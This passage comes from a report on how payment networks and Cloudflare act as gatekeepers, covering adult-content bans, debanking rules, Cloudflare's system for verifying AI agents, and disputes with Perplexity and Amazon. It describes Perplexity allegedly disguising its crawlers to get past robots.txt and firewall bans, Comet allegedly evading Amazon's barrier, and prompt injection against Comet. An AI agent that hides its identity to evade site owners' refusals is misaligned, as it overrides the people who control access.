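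Creators threatened to leave, and new sites began trying to recruit them. On 25 August, six days after announcing the ban, OnlyFans suspended it. The company said its banking partners had given assurances that it could support "all genres of creators", and refused to answer further questions. One creator, Lacy Lennon, asked, "How do we know it won't happen again?" The ban had probably gone further than the banks required, since large banks rarely change a risk policy within a week. The banks may instead have given way quickly, but only they and OnlyFans know what the assurances were.

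### Steam and itch.io remove adult games

In 2025 campaigners got products removed from online stores that mostly sold other things by complaining to payment firms. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, objected to *No Mercy*, a game with themes of rape and incest. The game store itch.io banned *No Mercy* in April, but the group then complained to payment firms about other games there and on Valve's Steam, the largest store for PC games.

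On 11 July, Collective Shout published an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving stores that carried games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. 404 Media asked the letter's co-signers whether they had tried to verify its accusations, but they did not reply. Both stores acted within two weeks. The table shows how the pressure passed from one organisation to the next.

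| Who acted | Whom it addressed | What it asked for or did |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Shout and co-signers | Six payment companies | Asked them to stop serving the stores |
| Mastercard, according to Valve | Processors and acquiring banks, which connect merchants to card networks | Contacted them about the matter; its exact message is not public |
| Processors | Valve | Said some games might break their rules and those of card networks and banks |
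| Valve, about 15 July | Game developers | Banned content that broke those rules and withdrew games from sale |
| itch.io, 23 July | Creators and customers | Hid all adult work from its search and browse pages |

Valve said it removed the games because losing a payment method would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam, according to 404 Media. In August, Valve said that in early July a bank behind PayPal had stopped handling Steam purchases in all but six currencies. This apparently happened before the open letter, suggesting that earlier complaints had reached the payment firms.

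Mastercard then said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, SQ Magazine reported. It said it allowed "all lawful purchases" on its network and only required merchants to prevent unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content.

Valve gave GamingOnLinux a different account, reported in *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard dealt only with processors and their banks. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to distribute legal games, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. The rule gives Mastercard "sole discretion", according to TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. It forbids illegal sales and those that Mastercard thinks may damage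 its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand.

The two accounts are compatible if Mastercard never judged any particular game. A processor that handles a forbidden sale can face penalties, while one that refuses a permitted sale loses only a little income. Processors therefore tend to read a vague rule strictly, and Mastercard can truthfully say that it did not ask for the result. But its statement that it allows all lawful purchases is misleading, because its own rule lets it refuse lawful ones. If Mastercard disagreed with the processors' reading, it could have told them or Valve, which had asked.

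In its *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for hiding adult work without warning. Gamepressure's *itch.io forced to „deindex” NSFW games after pressure from payment processors* reported that the store planned to audit its catalogue and then make creators confirm that the processors linked to their accounts allowed their adult work. Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games* reported that on 28 July the store said it had limited ability to push back because it was much smaller than Steam, and that losing PayPal or Stripe would hurt every creator. Because itch.io thought it did not have time to sort the work, it had hidden a large amount that was lawful and that nobody had complained about.

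Itch.io began to restore adult work to its search pages on 31 July, starting with free games. Paid work was harder to restore because Stripe told the store that it could not support sexually explicit content, citing restrictions from its own banks. The card networks generally permit such content from registered merchants. Valve offered developers whose games had been removed from Steam a credit towards listing another game there.

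### Fair-banking measures push the other way

On 7 August 2025, six days after Mastercard's denial, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The term covers refusing or restricting financial services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the provider disfavours for political reasons.

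The order gave federal bank regulators 180 days to remove reputational risk from the guidance and manuals they use to examine banks. Regulators also had to look for banks that had practised debanking and penalise them where the law allowed. Lenders in the government's small-business loan programmes had to try to identify customers they had wrongly dropped and offer to take them back.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining them for reputational risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve had announced a similar change in June. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would stop their staff from using reputational risk to criticise a bank or press it to close an account. The rule addresses the method Vullo used in 2018, but it would not bind a New York State agency like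 hers.

In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. It reported that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had restricted some lawful industries, including firearms, oil and gas, and adult entertainment, or required extra approval before serving them. JPMorgan was one of the nine, so the findings give some support to Stokely's complaint, but they do not show what happened to OnlyFans.

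These measures remove one reason for a bank to drop a customer, the fear that an examiner will object. The bank can still drop a customer it decides brings too much fraud or too many disputed charges. More importantly for websites, the measures work mainly through bank supervisors, and Visa and Mastercard are not banks. The order did not change Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, so banks must still protect Mastercard's reputation even if they stop worrying about their own.

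Two bills introduced in Congress earlier in 2025 differed on this point. The FIRM Act, which the Senate Banking Committee approved in March, concerned only regulators' use of reputational risk. The Fair Access to Banking Act also covered the card networks, and would bar them from refusing law-abiding customers for political or reputational reasons. Valve could have cited such a law in its dispute with the processors. The law could also force a card network to serve a site like the Daily Stormer, as long as the site stayed within the law.

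Officials have given banks opposite instructions. In 2018 a regulator urged them to consider how a gun group might damage their reputations, and in 2025 a president threatened to have them punished for that sort of caution. Financial firms can easily comply each time because they have broad discretion and cannot point to a law or contract that obliges them to refuse officials' demands.

### Why card payments are harder to replace than a reverse proxy

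When Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, DDoS-Guard could take over the same day without Cloudflare's permission. A replacement payment processor lacks that independence, because it and its acquiring bank are bound by the same Visa and Mastercard rules as the previous one.

The networks also help banks learn about one another's former customers. Mastercard runs a shared list, called MATCH, of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or breaking Mastercard's rules. An acquiring bank must check the list before it signs up a new merchant, and an entry normally stays there for five years. Reverse proxy providers have no equivalent list of websites they have rejected, and a competitor can decide for itself whether to believe news coverage of a rejection.

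A site's owner cannot build a replacement for the card networks either. Joshua Moon wrote his own filter to block attacks, and it worked immediately with visitors' browsers, but a new card network would be useless unless millions of cardholders and their banks joined. A devoted supporter may take the trouble to obtain cryptocurrency, as some WikiLeaks donors did, but someone buying a five-dollar game probably won't.

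Online stores and subscription sites are also vulnerable because thousands of sellers depend on one payment account. If a few games put Steam's account at risk, Valve can protect the rest of its business by removing them, and it has little reason to defend a developer who brings in almost no money. A payment firm can therefore affect what people publish by putting pressure on the store, without cutting anyone off. Card networks have since started programmes for AI agents that pay on a customer's behalf, and these programmes rely on the same banks and merchants.

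The size of the two networks also makes them vulnerable to pressure. They need almost every merchant and every bank to accept their cards, and a reputation for refusing lawful purchases could eventually bring regulation. Mastercard evidently felt some of that pressure in August 2025, when it publicly denied banning anything. A site with millions of paying customers, such as OnlyFans or Steam, can embarrass the networks in this way, but a small publisher that loses its account will rarely attract enough attention to make either company explain itself.

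## How AI agents are let in or kept out of websites

Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard now help decide which AI agents can reach a website. Cloudflare does this mainly through a verified list of automated visitors that it has identified and trusts. An agent signs its requests to show who operates it, Cloudflare checks the signature and the list, and the site's owner sets a rule for that kind of visitor. The owner makes the final decision but usually relies on Cloudflare's categories and judgements.

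Programs now request more web pages than people do. Cloudflare's traffic monitor, Radar, attributes 57.5 per cent of web page requests to automated visitors, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken humans, which he had not expected until late 2027, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Automated traffic includes crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk for search engines or AI training, so AI agents' share is smaller. WorkOS also quotes an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that agent traffic grew by about 7,851 per cent in a year, presumably from a very low base.

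Radar sees only Cloudflare's own network, which covers just under a quarter of all websites.

### Booking a flight

Lee's *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the best deal on a return flight to New York next month. Suppose the agent runs in a browser on its operator's computers, and the airline's website is behind Cloudflare.

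The agent's operator must first create a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the private key secret and publish the public key at a web address. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can then check with the public key. Web Bot Auth, a standard Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, sets out how to sign web requests with such keys.

When the agent asks for the airline's search page, the operator's software signs parts of the request, such as the airline's web address and an expiry time. It also adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the location of the public key. A copied signature won't work at another site or after it expires.

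Cloudflare receives the request before the airline does. It checks the signature against the public key, looks up the operator in its directory and applies the airline's rule for that kind of visitor. The rule may be to allow the request, block it or make the visitor pass a test. If the rule allows the request, Cloudflare passes it to the airline's server, and the agent can start comparing fares. The agent signs every later request in the same way.

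Before Web Bot Auth, a network usually recognised a bot by its IP address or by the name it gave in each request. Anyone can copy a name, and IP addresses change. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) calls both methods brittle.

### Identity, trust and the owner's choice

A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone with the operator's private key. An operator could sign every request and still overload the airline's server. The network has to judge separately whether to trust the operator, and the airline may refuse even a trustworthy agent.

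| Question | Who decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates this agent? | The network that checks the signature | The operator's public key |
| Does the operator behave well? | Cloudflare, for its own list | The operator's application and later conduct |
| May the agent use this site? | The site's owner | The owner's own interests |

Cloudflare's treatment of its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, illustrates the difference. The browser signs its requests, but Cloudflare always gives it a bot score of 1, which marks it as certainly automated. A site that blocks all visitors with low scores would therefore block Browser Rendering, unless the owner made an exception for signed agents. Cloudflare (2026) also wrote in April that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", so a site owner cannot decide whether to admit a visitor just by knowing that it is automated.

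According to The Decoder, Cloudflare let all verified bots through automatically until it changed the rules in July 2026. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate settings for search, agent and training bots, available to every customer, and a way to protect pages that carry ads. An airline can now admit agents that book flights and refuse crawlers that collect its pages for AI training, even if Cloudflare has verified both.

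### Getting on the list and staying there

A bot's operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and chooses one of two labels, verified bot or signed agent. A verified bot works for its operator, as OpenAI's GPTBot does when it collects pages. A signed agent generally works for an outside user. It signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and follows a separate policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Since August 2026, operators have been able to edit their applications, track their progress and declare how their bots use content, according to Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026).

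Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, as it stood in November 2025, listed these conditions for a bot:

- It made more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that Cloudflare could find it in sampled traffic.
- It served many sites, used a distinctive name and had public documentation.
- It kept to one request per second and stayed away from sensitive parts of a site.
- It checked robots.txt, the file in which a site states which automated visitors may fetch which pages, if it crawled the whole site.
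- Its purpose was benign or helpful to both site owners and users.

The traffic minimum is low for a commercial agent. WorkOS writes that an agent may visit hundreds or thousands of sites for a shopping task where a person would visit five, so a few users could generate enough requests. But a researcher's agent that visits a few sites a day would fall short of the minimum, however well it behaved.

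The condition about purpose gives Cloudflare more discretion. The policy excluded "scrapers", yet Cloudflare verifies GPTBot, which also copies pages in bulk. So Cloudflare has to decide which kinds of bulk copying are helpful, much as Mastercard decides which lawful sales might harm its brand.

In 2026 Cloudflare reduced the definition of "verified" to two conditions. An operator must declare itself honestly and must not abuse the trust it has earned, according to Lee and Elmore in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. Cloudflare will remove verified status from an operator that abuses that trust. The operator may still appear in BotBase, the directory that replaced the old list, because BotBase also covers bots that behave badly. Cloudflare had already removed Perplexity's crawler from the old list in 2025.

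Cloudflare publishes these conditions, so an operator can know most of the rules in advance, which Prince described in 2017 as the most basic part of due process. But the November 2025 policy included no notice period for removal and no way to appeal.

In October 2026 Cloudflare described a system that keeps checking verified bots after their approval. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) says the system measures whether bots respect robots.txt and the error code 429, which a server sends to tell a visitor to slow down. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reported that the system was already running internally. Cloudflare will use the results to place each bot in a trust band, which shows how consistently it respects sites' wishes and which behaviour led to the rating.

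Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar. Customers will later be able to choose how far down the bands a bot may fall before their site treats it differently, but Cloudflare has set no date. Until now, an operator could only keep or lose its verified status. The bands would let Cloudflare respond to smaller faults and would give the operator a warning.

The measurements suit crawlers better than agents. Robots.txt mainly concerns programs that fetch many pages, but an agent that books one flight may open only a few dozen pages and still misuse a customer's password. An operator could also get an unfairly low rating if Cloudflare doesn't know that it has a private licence to fetch pages that robots.txt closes to everyone else.

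### The person behind a shared agent

Thousands of people may use the same agent, and all their requests carry the signature of the company that operates it. If one person uses the agent to try stolen passwords on an airline's site, the airline can either put up with the abuse or block the agent and lose every honest customer who uses it.

As a partial solution, Amazon plans to give a separate key to each business that uses AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. Cloudflare and other networks could then tell those businesses apart, but the keys would not identify a business's individual users.

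Cloudflare announced further controls on 4 November 2026 in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), and explained its reasoning a day later in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The controls cover personal agents, which take instructions from a person and operate a browser or computer in the cloud. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots are examples, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Site owners can see which of these agents visit, block some of them only on pages with ads, and act against a single user of a shared agent.

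The last control relies on a hashed user ID, which is a code calculated from an input such as an account number. The same input always produces the same code, but the code does not reveal the input. The airline can therefore recognise and block an abusive account without learning whose it is, and the agent's other users can still book flights.

The airline never sees the user directly, so the ID presumably depends on the operator's record of its own accounts. If the operator lets people open new accounts freely, someone the airline has blocked can return with a new ID. The effect on privacy depends on how the operator creates the ID. If every site receives the same ID for the same person, the sites can combine their records of what that person does. Using a different ID for each site would prevent this.

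Cloudflare defends these controls by arguing that using an agent should not change the relationship between a user and a website. The site should still be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who sends an agent. Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause and says nearly all of them fall on websites, including disputed purchases and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the ads. It expects that sites will eventually be unable to block all agents, because most of their visitors will be agents. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gave no date for this and no figure for current agent traffic.

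In the same post, Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will develop open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. The coalition plans to submit its work to standards bodies, including the Internet Engineering Task Force. Cloudflare did not name the members. Membership matters because a site can hold a user to account only if the agent's operator adopts the standards, and operators may not want to share information about their customers.

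Agents that run on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, may have no company behind them to sign their requests, so networks can try to detect them by their behaviour. Cloudflare's detection system, Precursor, tracks cursor movements and other signs throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore report that the system made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites in one day, and that control of a visit often passes from a person to an agent and back.

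Mistakes in detecting bots could soon do more harm than wrongly blocking an agent. Lee and Elmore describe new responses to unwanted bots that Cloudflare planned for late 2026, including choosing at random whether to block, test or admit a suspected bot, and feeding it false information such as fake prices. They propose a queue for legitimate shopping agents instead. If Cloudflare mistook a legitimate AI travel agent for a hostile scraper on a site that used fake prices, the traveller might choose a flight based on a fake fare, and neither the traveller nor the agent's operator would know why the fare was wrong.

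### Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare's own wallet

An agent that reaches the payment page also needs the merchant to accept its payment. Cloudflare (2025) announced in October that it was working with the largest payment companies on a way to authenticate shopping agents. With its help, Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard developed Agent Pay, which are meant to let merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. *Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare post by Lohe and Allen, explains that both use Web Bot Auth, so a network like Cloudflare can check a shopping agent's signature. American Express planned to build its own programme on the same standard.

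The card networks could gain influence over whether an AI agent can open a shop's website, as well as whether it can pay. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*, a site owner could turn on a rule that admits every trusted agent registered with Visa or Mastercard and exempts it from the site's other bot defences. An agent that lost its registration would lose that exemption and might not be able to load the shop's pages. By contrast, visitors could still open WikiLeaks and Pornhub when the card networks refused payments to them.

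The effect would depend on how many shops used such a rule and how they treated unregistered agents, which they could still admit under another rule. But a shop that relied on the card networks to tell good agents from bad would be leaving decisions about visitors, as well as payments, to those networks.

Cloudflare is also building a payment service, Cloudflare Wallets, which it announced on 4 August 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). The wallets will give agents a way to pay and an optional identity that websites can verify. They use x402, an open protocol that lets a program pay for a page or a service as part of an ordinary web request. The user sets a budget, and the agent can buy content within it. Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare had already let sites charge crawlers, and that the new system extends this to any program and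 any resource. Burt (2026) reports in *Cloudflare launches digital wallet, tools for agentic AI identity and governance* that Cloudflare also launched tools for companies to oversee their agents.

The wallets could reduce the card networks' power, because an agent that Visa refused might still be able to pay a site through x402. They would involve Cloudflare in the agent's payment as well as its visit.

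Other companies also have some control over agents' access. Vercel, which hosts websites, and the online shop platform Shopify have adopted Web Bot Auth. Amazon runs both a platform for agents and the reverse proxy CloudFront. Under an agreement made with Cloudflare in April 2026, GoDaddy is adding Cloudflare's crawler controls to its hosting service, according to the news site Claw Times, letting customers allow AI crawlers, block them or ask them to pay. GoDaddy has more than 21 million customers, many of them small businesses. The two companies also agreed to support open standards for agents' identities.

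### Does one company's approval become a condition of entry?

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approved of the signing method but objected to how Cloudflare used it. To get on Cloudflare's list, an operator had to apply to the company, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare also removed entries whose traffic dropped off and restored them when it resumed. If websites came to treat this list as the main sign of a good agent, new and specialised agents would start at a disadvantage. Nemethi thought the arrangement was sensible for Cloudflare, because paying customers value a vetted list, but called it a moat protecting its business.

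Cloudflare's first reply is that anyone can use the standard. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that site owners choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners, and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". This is true of the signature, which any network or site can check without asking Cloudflare. An operator that Cloudflare refuses can still use the same key to identify itself elsewhere. But an open standard for proving identity does not determine whose judgement a site will rely on when deciding which agents to trust.

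Cloudflare's second reply addresses that point more directly. In October 2025, two months after Nemethi's article, it proposed a format for registries that anyone can publish. A registry is a plain list of web addresses where operators keep their public keys. A university, for example, could maintain a list of research agents for sites to import. Each operator can also publish a "card" with its name, contact details, purpose and expected request rate. This partly provides the neutral directory and portable descriptions that Nemethi had asked for.

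But when Cloudflare proposed the format, it was still working on letting customers use such registries in its security rules. Technically skilled site owners could import one immediately with Cloudflare's demonstration software, but for everyone else, the list that came with their reverse proxy was far easier to use. A rival registry would help an agent only if many sites used it, and site owners have little reason to look for one unless Cloudflare's list excludes an agent they want.

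The third reply is that site owners decide. This has been more accurate since July 2026, because verified status no longer guarantees entry and every customer can choose which of three broad types of bot to allow. Alvey (2026), in *One size doesn't fit all*, welcomed the change but argued that large sites need to choose between individual services. One publisher might want to block only Perplexity while negotiating a licence, but another had a deal with Perplexity and needed to block OpenAI. BotBase gives more detail about each bot, but The Decoder described it as a tool for enterprise customers. Few of Cloudflare's many non-paying customers are likely to examine agents one by one.

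The largest operators may also have more say over the rules. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). It lets a site stay visible in search while refusing AI training. Cloudflare had been pressing operators to use separate crawlers for separate purposes, so this looks like a compromise for companies that use the same crawler for search and AI training. A site that wants readers cannot easily block Google, which gives Google bargaining power that a new agent company lacks.

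Cloudflare has a conflict of interest because it assesses applications to join its list of bots from Browserbase and Anchor Browser, whose remote browsers compete with its own. Galilee and colleagues say that Cloudflare's own products get no privileged access. Outsiders can partly check this on Radar, where Cloudflare publishes the list and each bot's traffic, but they cannot see how it weighs an application. In the same post, they warn of a future in which a few companies own discovery, identity and payments and everyone else has to go through them. Cloudflare offers or is developing products in all three areas.

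Another project, Private Access Control Tokens, could let in agents whose operators are not on any list. Cloudflare announced it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a user, perhaps from past purchases, can issue an anonymous token that the user's agent can show to other sites. SecurityWorldMarket's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* (2026) reported that Cloudflare and the browser makers had committed to submitting a protocol of this kind for standardisation.

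Such tokens would protect privacy better than a signed name, but they could create new gatekeepers. PC Gamer's article on Cloudflare's plans, *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*, quoted a warning that once a system for anonymous proofs exists, "what gets proven can expand". Sites might, for example, start demanding proof of a Google account.

Nemethi is right to be concerned about dependence on one list, but agents do not yet generally need Cloudflare's approval to use a website. Most websites do not use Cloudflare, and those that do can admit agents it has not listed. An airline has a commercial reason to admit them if it loses bookings by blocking them. The owner of a small free site gains almost nothing from admitting them, so unlisted agents are most likely to depend on Cloudflare's judgement at such sites.

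## AI agents and crawlers that have been cut off, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots and accused it of disguising its crawlers to get past websites' bans. This is the best-documented case of a network company ceasing to trust an AI company. Cloudflare's default settings have also blocked whole classes of AI bots without any accusation of wrongdoing. Amazon has tried to keep AI shopping agents out of its store. Anthropic has switched off models and, according to users, closed accounts.

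### How Cloudflare tested Perplexity

Some Cloudflare customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still access their pages, even though the firewall was blocking both programs. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare investigated.

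Cloudflare's engineers bought several new domains that had no public links and that no search engine had indexed. They added a robots.txt file that banned all automated visitors and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their content in detail.

When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, more requests arrived labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Their IP addresses were outside the range Perplexity had published, and the addresses and networks changed as Cloudflare blocked them. Cloudflare found the same pattern on tens of thousands of domains. It counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones.

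When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and relied on other websites. This is good evidence that those requests had been supplying the content.

The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its program read the ban in the robots.txt file and stopped. When the engineers lifted the ban but showed the program a block page, it stopped again. No disguised requests followed in either case.

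Corral and colleagues do not say how many domains or questions they used. They identified the undeclared traffic using machine learning and network signals that they did not publish, so outsiders cannot check the daily totals. But anyone with a new domain could repeat the basic test. Cloudflare had offered much less evidence of the threats it cited to justify blocking Kiwi Farms.

### What the removal did

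Perplexity lost the automatic access that verified bots then had, but it could still reach some websites behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare added the disguised crawler's signature to a ready-made rule that blocks AI crawlers, and offered the rule to all customers, including those on free plans. Owners who wanted Perplexity's visits could leave the rule off. Paying customers who already blocked bots didn't need to change anything, because Cloudflare's system had classed the disguised traffic as automated.

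Cloudflare justified removing Perplexity from its list by citing its standards for crawlers, mainly that they identify themselves honestly and follow websites' instructions. Its announcement did not mention any warning to Perplexity or explain how the company could get back on the list. A year later, PPC Land's detailed history of Cloudflare's crawler rules mentioned the removal but no relisting.

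### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) argued that Cloudflare had confused a crawler with an assistant. A crawler collects millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them. Perplexity said its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, such as a question about a new restaurant's latest reviews, and uses the page immediately without storing it or training on it. Perplexity pointed out that Google's tools for fetching a page at a user's request also put that request ahead of robots.txt.

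Perplexity argued that blocking an AI assistant blocks the person who sent it. Someone who uses AI to research an illness would lose access to information that anyone with an ordinary browser could read. The company warned of "a two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure firms approve of a person's tools.

Perplexity also denied that the disguised traffic was its own, saying the 3 to 6 million daily requests were unrelated traffic from the remote-browser company Browserbase. It said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, for specialised tasks. Perplexity accused Cloudflare of hiding its method and refusing to answer questions, and suggested that Cloudflare had either misread the traffic or wanted publicity from accusing one of its own customers.

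If Perplexity is right about Browserbase, Cloudflare's count of undeclared requests was more than 60 times too high. But a mistaken count would not explain how Perplexity could answer questions about the contents of the test domains, which hardly anyone else knew existed. Even if Browserbase fetched those pages for Perplexity, Perplexity still obtained them after the owner had refused access. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity defended bypassing robots.txt rather than denying it.

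The argument about assistants is stronger, and AI companies still disagree about it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, which Cloudflare had praised four months earlier for obeying it. PPC Land reports that OpenAI gave much the same reason as Perplexity, that a fetch requested by a user is not automated crawling. In February 2026, however, Anthropic promised that all three of its programs would obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

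Ignoring robots.txt on a user's behalf has therefore become a fairly common position, but it does not justify hiding an agent's identity. A site owner who names Perplexity-User in a firewall rule has clearly refused it, and respecting the owner means accepting that refusal. A signature like those Web Bot Auth provides might also have settled the dispute about Browserbase by showing whose browsers sent the requests.

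### Blocks that accuse nobody

In July 2025, a month before it removed Perplexity, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. Many existing customers also chose to restrict them. By the time of the Perplexity announcement, more than 2.5 million websites had used Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training altogether.

Cloudflare changed these rules several times in 2026.

| Date announced | Rule | Effect on AI visitors |
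|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Separate settings for search, agent and training bots | An owner can allow search and agent bots, block them on pages with ads or block them everywhere |
| 1 July, from 15 September | A default for new sites | Training crawlers and agents cannot open pages with ads unless the owner lets them |
| 21 August | Extra disclosure by bots that both index pages for search and collect them for training | A bot whose operator refuses stays blocked wherever the owner has disallowed training |
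| 21 August | A question to new customers about whether their site earns money from ads | If so, the default disallows training; if not, Cloudflare adds no restrictions |

In July, Cloudflare planned to block agents by default from pages with ads on new sites, but the default for new sites that it described in August concerned only training. PPC Land reports both without explaining whether the second replaced the first for agents.

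Cloudflare treats an ad on a page as a sign that the owner built the page for people to look at. Its figures also show why owners might object to crawlers. Depending on the AI company, it counted between 118 and nearly 50,000 pages crawled for every visitor sent back to a site. This argument applies better to crawlers than to agents, because an agent may open a page for a user who wants to buy something, and the sale could be worth far more to the owner than an ad.

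The August rule deals with programs that serve both search and training, which an owner cannot block without also disappearing from search results. Cloudflare now expects the operator of such a program to:

- obey a request in robots.txt not to train on the site
- let owners keep their pages out of AI summaries
- show owners which of their pages it made available for training, with figures on how the site performed in search
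- demonstrate publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare called this "making Transparency the price of admission". An operator at least knows how to regain access, which Perplexity did not in 2025. But the conditions are demanding. According to PPC Land, no major operator at the time reported page by page what it had taken for training. Google introduced a control over AI summaries only in June 2026, on the day the UK's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on the company. A small search company would have to build all this before it could include sites whose owners refuse training in its results.

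A default block requires no complaint or evidence against the visitor, and nobody notifies the visitor's operator. The site's owner can lift the block, but many owners never change a default. An agent company may therefore lose access to thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of it. Cloudflare reduces this problem by not blocking access by default to new sites without ads, so their owners make the choice.

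Site owners who block AI crawlers can also lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, which found that news publishers who banned AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. PPC Land also reports a loss of 23.1 per cent of monthly visits from the same body of work, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The bans don't fully protect publishers either, since TollBit, a company that measures AI traffic, found that 15 per cent of AI page fetchers in Europe had reached pages that robots.txt put off limits. Blocking at the network is harder to ignore than robots.txt, but it works best against companies that identify themselves honestly.

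### What Cloudflare sells to both sides

Cloudflare sells protection to websites and also wants to arrange AI companies' access to them. On 1 July 2025, around the time of the first default block, it opened a private trial of a system that let sites charge crawlers for each page. A year later it abandoned that approach in favour of paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer.

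Cloudflare has also taken on the team from Human Native, a marketplace for AI training data, and is building an "AI Index" that will let AI developers subscribe to updates from participating websites instead of crawling them. Developers may be willing to pay more for approved access as more sites refuse crawlers, and Cloudflare hopes to provide that access.

Cloudflare answers that crawling is expensive for developers and may collect duplicates, spam and illegal material. It says a direct feed would give them cleaner data and spare websites the repeated visits. It also says, as it does of the verified list, that website owners decide.

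That is a reasonable case for the feed, but Cloudflare still has a conflict of interest. It designs the defaults, decides which bots meet its conditions and stands to earn money when a blocked company looks for another way in. There is no evidence that this influenced its treatment of Perplexity, and the customers' complaints are enough to explain it. But a company that loses its listing and suspects that the conflict played a part has no independent body to complain to.

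### Amazon sues over Comet

Amazon acted as a store owner rather than an infrastructure firm in its dispute with Perplexity. The case matters to other sites because it tests whether a site's owner can use the law to exclude an agent that a customer has chosen.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can search for products and buy them through the user's Amazon account. Before Comet, in November 2024, Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon objected, and it says Perplexity agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

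After detecting Perplexity's Comet browser, Amazon contacted the company on 4 August 2025 and said that agents had to identify themselves. Comet's requests carried the same browser name as Google Chrome, so they looked like a human shopper's. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier.

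Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a formal letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), which gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. Pacific time on 3 November to comply. The letter relied on Amazon's Conditions of Use, which require agents to identify themselves, and on two laws against computer intrusion, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian equivalent. Amazon sued on 4 November.

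Perplexity therefore had about three months of warnings and a published rule, far more notice than Cloudflare's announcement suggests it received over its crawlers. But following the rule would not have guaranteed access, because the letter also told Perplexity to respect whatever Amazon decided about agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a distinct browser name would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

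### Security, advertising and the customer's choice

Amazon argued that Comet endangered its customers. Researchers had shown that the browser was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives an AI system new instructions. A malicious page could use this to steal information from an account the agent could access. Amazon added that Comet might miss the best price or fail to combine a purchase with an existing delivery. It compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

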